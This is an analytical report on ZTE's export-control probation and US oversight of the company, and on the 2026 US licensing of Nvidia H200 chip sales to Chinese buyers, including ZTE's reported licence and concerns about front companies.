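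Kinkeade's extension made the audit timetable unclear. One clause suggests that the six yearly audits began when the monitor's original term ended, which would make the last report due in May 2026. But another makes the coordinator responsible for the audits only after the monitor's term under any related court orders. If the audits began after the extended term, the last report would be due in May 2028, just before the probation ends.

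### Inspections at ZTE's sites in China

ZTE must also allow US officials to carry out end-use checks, which are inspections to confirm that an exported item is being used where and how its licence allows. An understanding between the US Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry normally governs such checks in China, but the June 2018 settlement exempts checks on ZTE's transactions after 2 March 2017. For those transactions, ZTE can't turn inspectors away for bypassing the ministry.

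Few Chinese buyers are in this position, because few have had to negotiate with BIS to survive. An ordinary buyer may accept conditions on a particular licence, but it has no separate contract with BIS covering everything it buys under the EAR. ZTE signed one to get its American suppliers back, and it could be banned again if it refuses an inspection. The inspection clause would cover any H200 chips ZTE received in China under its 2026 licence.

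ZTE's consent to inspections may still not be enough, because the Chinese government controls which foreign officials may enter the country and what they may do there. The clause removes one possible excuse for ZTE, but it can't oblige Beijing, which did not sign the settlement, to admit inspectors. The settlement also doesn't require BIS to publish how often it inspects ZTE or what it finds.

### What is public about the results

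The most important evidence, the monitor's reports, is confidential. The plea agreement keeps the reports private unless ZTE and the government agree to release them, the law requires it, or the government decides that disclosure would help it do its job. The Justice Department reasoned that the reports would contain business secrets and that publishing them could make ZTE less cooperative.

The settlement with BIS does not require anyone to publish the coordinator's reports or the audits, so outsiders do not know whether the coordinator has found illegal shipments or how ZTE responded to any recommendations. If the coordinator has kept to the minimum schedule since August 2018, BIS had received at least 17 regular reports by July 2026.

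BIS had not publicly declared a breach or activated the second ban by the time ZTE received its H200 licence. This is some evidence that the coordinator has found nothing on the scale of the Iranian trade, but only weak evidence that there were no smaller violations, because BIS can choose not to punish those.

Most of the other public information comes from ZTE. Its chief export control compliance officer writes a quarterly letter to business partners, *首席出口管制合规官致业务合作伙伴的季度通讯稿*. According to the letter, the British Standards Institution certified ZTE's export control programme in late 2025 under ISO 37301, an international standard for compliance management. The institution praised senior managers' attention to compliance and how ZTE assigned responsibility for particular risks. In the letter for the second quarter of 2026, ZTE said it had revised its compliance manuals and assessed the warning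 signs of possible violations.

These are reasonable steps for a company on probation, and a large change from 2011, when ZTE's lawyers were drafting plans to evade export controls. But certification mainly covers how a company organises its compliance, so it is a poor substitute for an audit of what ZTE shipped and to whom. ZTE also chose which of the institution's comments to repeat.

### The foreign-bribery investigation

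The most serious later allegations concern bribery. Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (December 2025) reported that the Justice Department had moved ahead that year with an investigation under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials to win business. Two people familiar with the matter said the department suspected bribery in ZTE's South American deals, and one mentioned Venezuela. Officials were working on a settlement of more than $1 billion, possibly $2 billion or more, based partly on what ZTE had allegedly gained from corrupt contracts.

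ZTE confirmed the next day that it was in talks with the Justice Department. It said it had "zero-tolerance" for corruption, that its operations were normal and that it would defend its rights by legal means, according to Caixin's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025) and TMTPost's *ZTE Acknowledges U.S. FCPA Compliance Probe, Affirms Normal Operations* (2025). The investigation is therefore well established, but the possible size of a settlement comes from Reuters' anonymous sources.

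In 2015 the ethics council of Norway's government pension fund linked ZTE to corruption allegations in 18 countries, covering 1998 to 2014, and recommended that the fund exclude the company. Authorities in ten of those countries had opened investigations.

The American bribery case advanced in 2025. The Justice Department paused such cases early that year and in June issued guidelines that gave priority to national security and fair opportunities for American companies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. The case fits both priorities well because ZTE is a Chinese telecoms company suspected of bribing officials for contracts.

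Bribery could also put ZTE's access to American suppliers at risk. One of Reuters' sources said the Commerce Department was examining the same facts to see whether ZTE had broken the 2018 settlement. Paying a bribe abroad is not in itself an export violation, but the settlement requires ZTE to comply with its 2017 plea agreement, which barred it from committing any federal felony during its criminal probation.

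The dates could complicate that argument. One source told Reuters that the latest bribery-related act took place in 2018, but did not give the month. ZTE was on criminal probation throughout that year, but its ten-year probation with BIS began only on 8 June. BIS would have a stronger case if the act took place after that date.

Kinkeade's 2022 ruling on the alleged visa fraud gave BIS a possible reason to declare a breach, at least for conduct after June 2018, but BIS is not known to have acted on it.

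No settlement of the bribery case appears to have become public in 2026. Reuters had reported that any deal would need the Chinese government's approval, which may slow the talks or prevent an agreement. ZTE reported no material litigation or arbitration for the first half of the year, but that does not show the investigation has ended, because talks with prosecutors are not litigation.

ZTE's accounts are better evidence of whether it has paid. It made a net profit of about 2.8 billion renminbi in the first half of 2026. A $1 billion penalty, or roughly 7 billion renminbi, would have turned that into a large loss, as a penalty of the same size did in 2018. ZTE's miscellaneous non-operating items, where we would expect such a penalty to appear, came to a net cost of only 1.6 million renminbi. ZTE therefore very probably did not record a settlement of the reported size in those six months.

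### Restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission

While BIS supervised ZTE's purchases, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, restricted its US sales. In March 2021 the FCC put equipment from ZTE, Huawei and three other Chinese companies on its first "Covered List" of products that pose a national security risk. Congress had required the list in a 2020 law and based it partly on Section 889, its 2018 procurement ban. In November 2022 the FCC adopted rules to stop approving new equipment on the list. ZTE needs that approval to sell new radio equipment in the United States.

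The companies on the list also had until 8 March 2023 to name every subsidiary and affiliate that made such equipment. ZTE named one. In March 2025, in answer to an FCC inquiry, it disclosed 15 more subsidiaries and affiliates, some of which it had since dissolved. FCC staff concluded that 11 of the 15 might make covered equipment. ZTE still did not update its public filing, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026).

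In August 2026 the FCC proposed to fine ZTE $188,491, the legal maximum for a single continuing violation, and ordered it to complete the list. ZTE had 30 days to pay or contest the fine. The FCC called the apparent violation wilful, which in this area of law means only that a company knew what it was doing, whether or not it intended to break a rule. The evidence on the 11 firms is tentative, because staff relied on public sources such as business directories, company websites and universities' lists of prohibited suppliers.

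The fine is trivial for ZTE, and a breach of FCC rules would not automatically violate its probation with BIS. But the case again raises the question of whether ZTE gives US regulators complete information. It is much less serious than ZTE's lies about Iran, because ZTE privately gave the FCC the names when asked.

### ZTE's probation in July 2026

ZTE was still on probation with the Bureau of Industry and Security in July 2026. Its settlement with the bureau had no provision for ending the ten-year term early, and the end of the criminal case in March 2022 did not shorten it.

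ZTE's *2024-2025年度中兴通讯关于出口管制合规的管理层承诺声明*, a management statement on export compliance, warned employees that violations could lead the United States to reactivate the suspended denial order. In December 2025, Reuters described the ten-year agreement as still in effect. The probation also covered ZTE Kangxun, the unit reported to have received the H200 licence.

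## How Washington opened H200 sales to China

Until December 2025, even a Chinese company with a clean record had little chance of buying an H200 legally, because BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications. On 8 December, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, and that other American chipmakers would be eligible too (Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). The US government would take a 25% share, up from the 15% it had wanted in August from H20 sales.

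### Why Trump allowed the sales

Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Privately, officials were thinking about Huawei, which makes its own AI chips. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that Trump saw less risk in selling the H200 because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market to overwhelm Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Semafor described selling the H200 as a compromise between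 people who opposed all sales of advanced chips and people who feared losing the market to Chinese competitors. Some in the White House also thought the Biden administration's controls had largely failed.

Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump intensively for the change. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day, according to sources in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Teter also helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group.

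The argument about Huawei is only partly convincing. Over the next five months, companies applied to send China more than 3.4 million American chips. Applying is easy, so that figure may overstate demand, but Chinese buyers would have had little reason to seek so many if Huawei could supply enough comparable chips.

### Which chips and buyers qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the announcement into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

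The H200 is well within both limits, and Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names as an example, only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped from a third country or transferred between companies inside China. BIS also presumes denial for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries. Alibaba could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia.

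An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify that it meets nine requirements, or commit to doing so before it ships. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

### The cap at half of US sales

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures this cap in shipments in its introduction to the rule, but in total processing performance in the binding text. The two measures give the same result for a single model because every unit has the same processing performance.

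Under the cap, China can receive in total up to half as many H200s as Nvidia has sold to American customers between the chip's launch and the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold a million to American customers, for example, China could receive up to 500,000. This allowance will probably grow slowly as American customers move to newer chips.

The cap also makes it harder for Nvidia to repeat its earlier strategy of designing weaker chips for China. A chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero, however far it falls below the performance limits.

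Two other requirements protect American buyers. The exporter must show that its sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that making chips for China won't use factory capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States. The second requirement is hard to check because it depends on what the factory would have made instead.

### US testing and the government's 25%

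Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the exporter's description. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. It can test a sample that it chooses from each batch. The tests should stop an exporter from passing off a more powerful chip as an H200, but they don't help officials track the chips afterwards.

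Testing in the United States also lets the government collect its 25%. The export rule contains no fee or revenue share. Trump instead imposed a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the tariff and the export rule used the same performance thresholds. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips for testing and pay the tariff before it can send them to China.

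Collecting the money through an import tariff has a legal advantage, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. However, a law firm's briefing on JD Supra described Trump's December offer as access to China in exchange for a 25% fee. An opponent could argue in court that the tariff is really an export tax, because the chips enter the US only to be re-exported. The government could answer that it is taxing an import, which the law allows.

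The tariff may also bring in more or less than 25% of Nvidia's revenue from China, since customs officers charge it on a chip's import value rather than on the price the Chinese buyer pays.

### Customer screening

A company in China can use H200s without owning them by renting computing power from a cloud provider. The exporter must therefore tell BIS how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and protects its data centre. It must also list any intended cloud customers that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

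Cloud providers face further limits. Unless BIS agrees, they may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to users not disclosed in the licence application. They also may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the limit on weights would require it to get BIS's permission before doing that with a model trained on licensed H200s. The rule doesn't address open publication, so BIS may read the limit more narrowly.

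### The bar on military use

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be a military user, be on the Entity List or be subject to certain US sanctions. The buyer may not give such parties remote access to the chips.

An exporter depends heavily on the buyer for this information. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't require Nvidia to inspect the chips after delivery. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), Teter later told congressional investigators under oath that he knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where delivered H200s had ended up.

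### Nothing about a buyer's past violations

The rule contains no condition about a buyer's past violations of export law. An exporter doesn't have to tell BIS whether its customer has pleaded guilty to an export crime, lied to investigators or accepted probation.

This omission matters for ZTE because the clause on the Entity List covers only companies that are on the list when they buy, and BIS removed ZTE and ZTE Kangxun in 2017. An active denial order would block a sale under other parts of the EAR, but ZTE's is suspended. An application to supply ZTE Kangxun could therefore receive the same case-by-case review as one to supply a company that had never broken the rules.

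BIS officials knew ZTE's history without an exporter telling them, and under case-by-case review they could refuse a licence because of it. But the rule did not require them to consider that history or explain how much weight they gave it.

### Bargaining over the terms

The rule did not lead to immediate sales. On 3 February 2026, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the licences were still waiting for a national security review. Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether they could get licences and on what conditions.

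Nvidia negotiated those conditions with the government and with its customers. Evans reported, citing the transcript of Teter's interview, that a senior Commerce official asked Teter to help work out terms on which Chinese companies could buy the chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers, then included their edits in a proposal to the government.

Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the two House committees that questioned Teter, objected to Nvidia "helping Chinese companies like Alibaba negotiate the security conditions", according to Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Consulting buyers is not improper in itself, since a security condition is of little use if the buyer can't carry it out. But the conditions were supposed to restrain the buyers, and Nvidia had a financial interest in terms they would accept. The government therefore needed to examine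 the proposal independently.

In March, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were also considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's comparable chips counting towards the total. The January rule contains no such limit, but BIS can add conditions to individual licences.

By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to a Reuters report summarised in The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Buyers could order from Nvidia or from approved distributors, which included Lenovo and Foxconn, according to TrendForce.

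No chips had arrived at that point. Lutnick said Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect China's chip industry and avoid dependence on the United States. Trump's policy was partly meant to offer Beijing a chip it would accept after it blocked the weaker H20, and it had not yet achieved that aim.

### Kessler's control of licensing

Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to several people quoted in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, and earlier under secretaries rarely intervened in individual cases. The people quoted said Lutnick often demanded final approval too, which delayed chip licences and staff travel.

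Three people later told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff in the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals for China (The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

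Both accounts could be true, since Kessler may have slowed licensing in general while giving priority to the H200. An official who can veto any licence can also decide which applications move first. However, the evidence for pressure on staff comes from anonymous sources. The Information published its account in November 2026, so "recent months" may refer to applications later than those BIS had approved by May.

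Overruling another department could be lawful, because departments often disagree about licences and someone has to decide. But the January rule relies on officials' judgement in each case. If BIS's leadership had already decided that H200 applications should succeed, case-by-case review would have offered much less protection than the rule appears to provide.

### The records Mast released

Outsiders knew little about how BIS applied the rule until 19 November 2026, when Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records. He did so using a power in the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the current controls. Congress was investigating Nvidia's business in China at the time, after a scandal involving Huang, who had left as chief executive. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)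 called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026) puts the number of chips requested at 3,444,160. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), citing a BIS summary dated 11 May, reports that BIS had approved 879,868 of them under 21 applications. Both figures combine Nvidia and AMD chips, so they aren't counts of H200s.

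BIS had therefore approved about a quarter of the chips that companies requested. The published figures for four large buyers show how uneven the results were:

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba and subsidiaries | 948,950 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 100% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
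| All other buyers | 2,298,210 | 607,868 | 26% |
| **Total** | **3,444,160** | **879,868** | **26%** |

Alibaba's approval equals the reported limit of 75,000 chips per customer, and Tencent's is twice that. BIS may have counted Tencent's subsidiaries as separate customers, or approved two ways of buying the same 75,000 chips, such as directly from Nvidia and through a distributor. In the second case, the total of 879,868 would overstate how many chips China could receive.

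The totals also don't show that BIS refused the other 2.56 million chips. It could have reduced some requests, returned some applications without a decision or still been considering others on 11 May. Some requests may have overlapped if several suppliers applied to serve the same buyer.

The cap at half of US sales would have limited exports in any case. Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped at least 1.76 million chips of the same models to American customers to export all 879,868 approved chips, and nearly 6.9 million to export all those requested.

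Caixin reported that many of the approved applications, including those for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, had not led to shipments. Reuters had likewise found in May that no H200s had reached the approved buyers. When Mast released the records, Nvidia said it had received some licences, under strict conditions and for limited volumes, but had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its Chinese sales. The allegation concerns the intermediaries in Nvidia's applications, and the committee did not present it as proven.

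### Approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list

The four buyers named in the table are also on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total, according to figures in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who specialises in technology competition with China, told Reuters that this share was "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed national security. He said the listed companies had received the chips, but the figures were for approved sales. His objection to BIS's decisions still applies, because officials had agreed to the sales whether or not the chips arrived.

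The dates weaken that objection somewhat. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS could not have relied on those later designations, though it could have considered the same evidence about the companies.

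The January rule doesn't automatically bar companies on the Pentagon's list either. It excludes military users as the EAR define them, companies on the Entity List, and companies under certain sanctions. The Pentagon could therefore call Alibaba a Chinese military company while BIS allowed it to buy AI chips. BIS would still have to conclude that Alibaba was not a military user under the EAR definition, and the approval totals don't show how it reached that conclusion.

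BIS approved 24% of the chips requested for the four listed companies together and 26% of those requested for other buyers. Alibaba's very large request lowers the first figure, and the other three companies received everything they asked for. These figures give little reason to think BIS was much stricter with companies the Pentagon regarded as linked to China's armed forces.

Commerce defended its approach by citing the rule's additional national security requirements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on Nvidia's exports to China were needed (Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). Mast disagreed with how Commerce had handled the matter and blamed Kessler rather than Lutnick (Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026)). This may understate Lutnick's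 responsibility, since Commerce staff had told Bloomberg that he often insisted on making the final decision himself.

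## What ZTE was licensed to buy in July 2026, and what followed

On 14 July 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared three more Chinese companies to buy advanced American AI chips. According to the text published by The Standard, ZTE Kangxun and a server maker called Maginfra could buy Nvidia's H200. Zhuhai Hengqin Yunxiang Zhisheng Network Technology, a subsidiary of the Chinese cloud computing company Kingsoft, could use some AMD chips that compete with the H200.

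Reuters relied on documents and two people familiar with the matter, but did not say who had written the documents. ZTE, Maginfra, Kingsoft, Nvidia, AMD and China's commerce ministry did not respond to its questions, and BIS did not reply immediately. There is still good reason to believe the report, because Reuters had named Alibaba and Tencent as approved buyers in May, and the licensing records that Congress published in November confirmed this.

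### What is not public about the licence

Reuters did not say how many chips ZTE could buy, when BIS approved the sale or what conditions it set. BIS could have approved it well before the news came out on 14 July.

ZTE's order could be anywhere from a few thousand chips to many tens of thousands. Among the public approvals, BYD's was for 4,000 chips and Tencent's was for 150,000. In May, Reuters reported a limit of 75,000 chips per company, but ZTE may have asked for far fewer.

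If BIS approved the sale under case-by-case review, the January rule's conditions on military use and customer screening would apply, along with the inspections ZTE accepted as part of its probation. BIS may have added other conditions.

It is also unclear what ZTE wanted the chips for. The Tom's Hardware article *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* assumed the chips would go into ZTE's own data centres, because the company had joined the industry's move into cloud computing and AI. But ZTE also sells servers, so it could have planned to put the chips in machines for its customers. BIS approved at least one other Chinese company, New Matrix, for that kind of work.

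ZTE Kangxun, the company named on the approval, handled ZTE's international procurement during the Iranian trade. A purchasing unit could buy H200s for ZTE's own use or for resale, so its name on the approval doesn't show which was planned.

If ZTE kept the chips, inspectors could look for them at its sites. If it sold them inside servers, US officials would have more trouble finding them, because they would end up with companies that had made no such agreement with BIS. BIS could have reduced this risk by naming ZTE's customers in the licence and requiring them to accept checks. Under the January rule, BIS presumes that it will refuse permission to transfer chips between companies in China, so ZTE could not freely resell them.

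### Why ZTE is missing from the May records

ZTE is not among the buyers BIS had approved by 11 May, the date of the summary that Mast later released. The records cover approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). At least three explanations would fit both the records and the July report:

- **BIS approved ZTE after 11 May.** Reuters called ZTE one of the "latest" companies to receive approval. But it also said only that nobody had previously reported ZTE's clearance, which could therefore have been older.
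- **ZTE's permission came under another company's application.** The exporter normally applies for the licence, and Chinese buyers could order through distributors as well as from Nvidia. A summary organised by main customer might leave out some of the companies allowed to buy or handle the chips.
- **The summary was incomplete.** BIS may have left out some approvals, or recorded ZTE's permission somewhere else.

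Some evidence suggests that BIS approved more chips after the summary. In November the *New York Times* reported that BIS had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or handle H200s, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The newspaper's sources said that several companies, including BYD, each had approval for tens of thousands of chips, whereas the May summary listed only 4,000 for BYD. If both figures are right, BIS increased BYD's allowance after 11 May and could have approved ZTE in the same period. But the sources may have been imprecise, so this is only weak support for the first explanation.

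### Why BIS could approve a sale to ZTE

The 2018 ban would have blocked this sale, but BIS lifted it after ZTE paid its fine and funded the escrow account. A suspended denial order does not restrict purchases, so in July 2026 ZTE Kangxun needed a licence for the H200 for the same reason as any other Chinese buyer.

Several other US measures have applied to ZTE or might apply to it, but they affect an H200 sale in different ways:

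| Measure | Effect on an H200 sale | ZTE Kangxun's position |
|---|---|---|
| Denial order | Forbids the sale if active | Suspended until probation ends |
| Entity List | Rules out case-by-case review under the January rule | Removed in March 2017 |
| Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies | Does not block the sale automatically | Not among the listed buyers that Congress highlighted |
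| Section 889 and the FCC's Covered List | None, because they restrict ZTE's own sales | Both apply to ZTE's equipment |

The approval is some evidence that ZTE Kangxun was not back on the Entity List in 2026. BIS can license a sale to a listed company, but not under the easier policy for the H200, and Reuters would probably have mentioned such an unusual licence.

It is less clear whether ZTE is on the Pentagon's list. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) noted that all four companies highlighted by the House committee were on it. ZTE was not one of the four, but the committee chose them from the May approvals, which did not include ZTE, so its absence does not show that the Pentagon left it off the list.

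### Maginfra and the empty offices

Maginfra, the other company cleared to buy H200s according to the July report, became controversial for reasons unrelated to ZTE. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Maginfra's office appeared to be unused. Analysts linked the company to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the newspaper's findings, bases the link on shared patents and staff.

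An unused office is weak evidence on its own, since a company can register at one address and work at another. Shared patents and staff are more worrying, but they do not prove that Inspur controls Maginfra or would receive its chips. The January rule excludes Inspur from these sales because it is on the Entity List, but it does not automatically exclude a separate company that employs some of the same people. If Maginfra were buying for Inspur, though, Inspur would be getting around the listing.

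Other reporting on Inspur makes that possibility harder to dismiss. After the 2023 listing, Inspur renamed its California business Aivres and kept its offices and workforce, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). The newspaper said that at least $5.6 billion of advanced American technology reached China through this business from April 2024 to February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200. Aivres allegedly sent these servers to Southeast Asia, and from there they went on to China.

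On 7 November the *New York Times* described a second approved company, New Matrix, with no visible presence at its address. The company was 17 months old, and BIS had cleared it to assemble H200s into AI servers. Its listed office, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The park's managers had no record of the company. According to Times of AI, two of New Matrix's main owners appeared in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

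The newspaper also found that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that the Commerce Department or Nvidia was checking carefully enough whether buyers followed the licence terms. HardverFokusz.hu reported that Tobin was also concerned that chips meant for server assembly could reach prohibited networks.

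BIS replied that it carefully reviewed every application for national security risks. It pointed to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and to more than 90 enforcement officers it had hired in 2026. Both suggest more enforcement, but the 2025 total is less than a third of the $1 billion that ZTE alone paid in 2018. Neither figure shows whether BIS had checked who was behind these buyers before it approved them, which was the newspaper's main question. A visit to New Matrix's listed address would have been an easy first check.

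According to Times of AI, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo argued that China's armed forces would be foolish to rely on American technology, and added that Beijing let in very few H200s. His first point is about what those forces should want, but the US government restricted the chips because it thought they could be useful to them. His second point is more persuasive, because a licence creates little risk if the chips never arrive.

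On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts. Its announcement did not name the fronts, accuse ZTE or mention Maginfra. Although ZTE appeared in the same Reuters report as Maginfra, the newspaper's findings about Maginfra are not evidence against ZTE.

With Maginfra and New Matrix, BIS officials have to establish who the buyer really is. ZTE is a large listed company that BIS already supervises, but it has a history of hiding sales behind other companies, so officials would need to watch where any H200s it received went next.

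### Beijing's limits on imports

Besides the US licence, ZTE needed permission from the Chinese government, which decided which companies could import H200s. Tom's Hardware said in July that it was not known whether Beijing would let ZTE import any. The site described China's decisions as case by case, with no clear public rules.

Beijing had blocked the chips in the spring, but by early July it was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases. It wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in China's AI industry while still aiming for self-sufficiency, according to analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). The H200 is much better suited to training than the H20, which fits that explanation. Letting in a small number would help the most important projects without taking many customers from Chinese chipmakers.

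The July Reuters report on ZTE also mentioned that some Chinese cloud companies had begun telling partners and clients they might soon have H200s. Few of the chips had arrived, however. On the day the report was published, a US trade official told a congressional hearing that only "a very small quantity of chips" had been shipped so far, according to CNBC, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The next day, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described deliveries as negligible, even though more buyers had licences.

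The first substantial deliveries became public in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 H200s, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Moon's (2026) *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Other Chinese companies could follow. Tencent's 10,000 chips were about 7% of the 150,000 in BIS's May summary. The two companies' combined 20,000 were about 1% of the more than two million H200s that Chinese technology companies reportedly had on order at the start of the year.

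James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing also required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside mainland China. James put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips, above the 75,000 limit reported in May. BIS may have raised the limit, or the two reports may have counted different things.

Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. US policy helps explain why companies could not send them somewhere with more power. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing, so a sale there can qualify for the easier H200 policy, unlike a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in most other countries. Hong Kong was therefore one of the few places that could satisfy both the US and Chinese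 governments.

### Chips in Hong Kong and Nvidia's halt

By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Times of AI. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so running that many at full power would take about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or other equipment.

EconoTimes reported that BIS's May summary labelled its entries "Approved, not shipped", and in July a US official still considered the number of shipments very small. If 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong by November, most of them probably arrived between July and November. American sellers would then have sent about 30 times as many H200s to Hong Kong as ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received by August.

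It also makes Beijing's limits a less reliable safeguard than Nvidia's reply suggested. The limits kept most H200s off the mainland but didn't stop them from leaving the United States. If Beijing relaxed its policy, the chips would have only a short distance to travel. BIS would then depend on its licence conditions and its ability to check who received the chips.

Nvidia said on 19 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The large stock in Hong Kong would be a good commercial reason to stop, since buyers had little use for more chips that they could not import or run. Congress was also investigating Nvidia at the time. Nvidia's decision does not cancel the licences that BIS had already granted, and a distributor might still have chips to deliver.

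No H200s are publicly known to have reached ZTE. The August reports named only ByteDance and Tencent as recipients, and none of the chips in Hong Kong is known to belong to ZTE. If Beijing mainly wanted to help companies train large models, ZTE may have been a low priority because it is primarily an equipment maker. It would have had a better case if it planned to build the chips into servers for companies Beijing wanted to help.

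## Does the ZTE licence show a shift in US chip policy?

US chip policy shifted in December 2025, when President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. ZTE's licence, which Reuters reported seven months later, is mainly a result of that decision. The licence also shows that BIS was willing to apply the new policy to a company that had admitted 380 export violations and was still on probation.

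BIS has not explained why it approved the sale, and several explanations are possible. The agency may no longer consider a buyer's past violations, or ZTE may simply have benefited from a policy change meant for all buyers. ZTE may also have earned its access by paying its penalties, or the United States may now be trading away export enforcement in its dealings with China.

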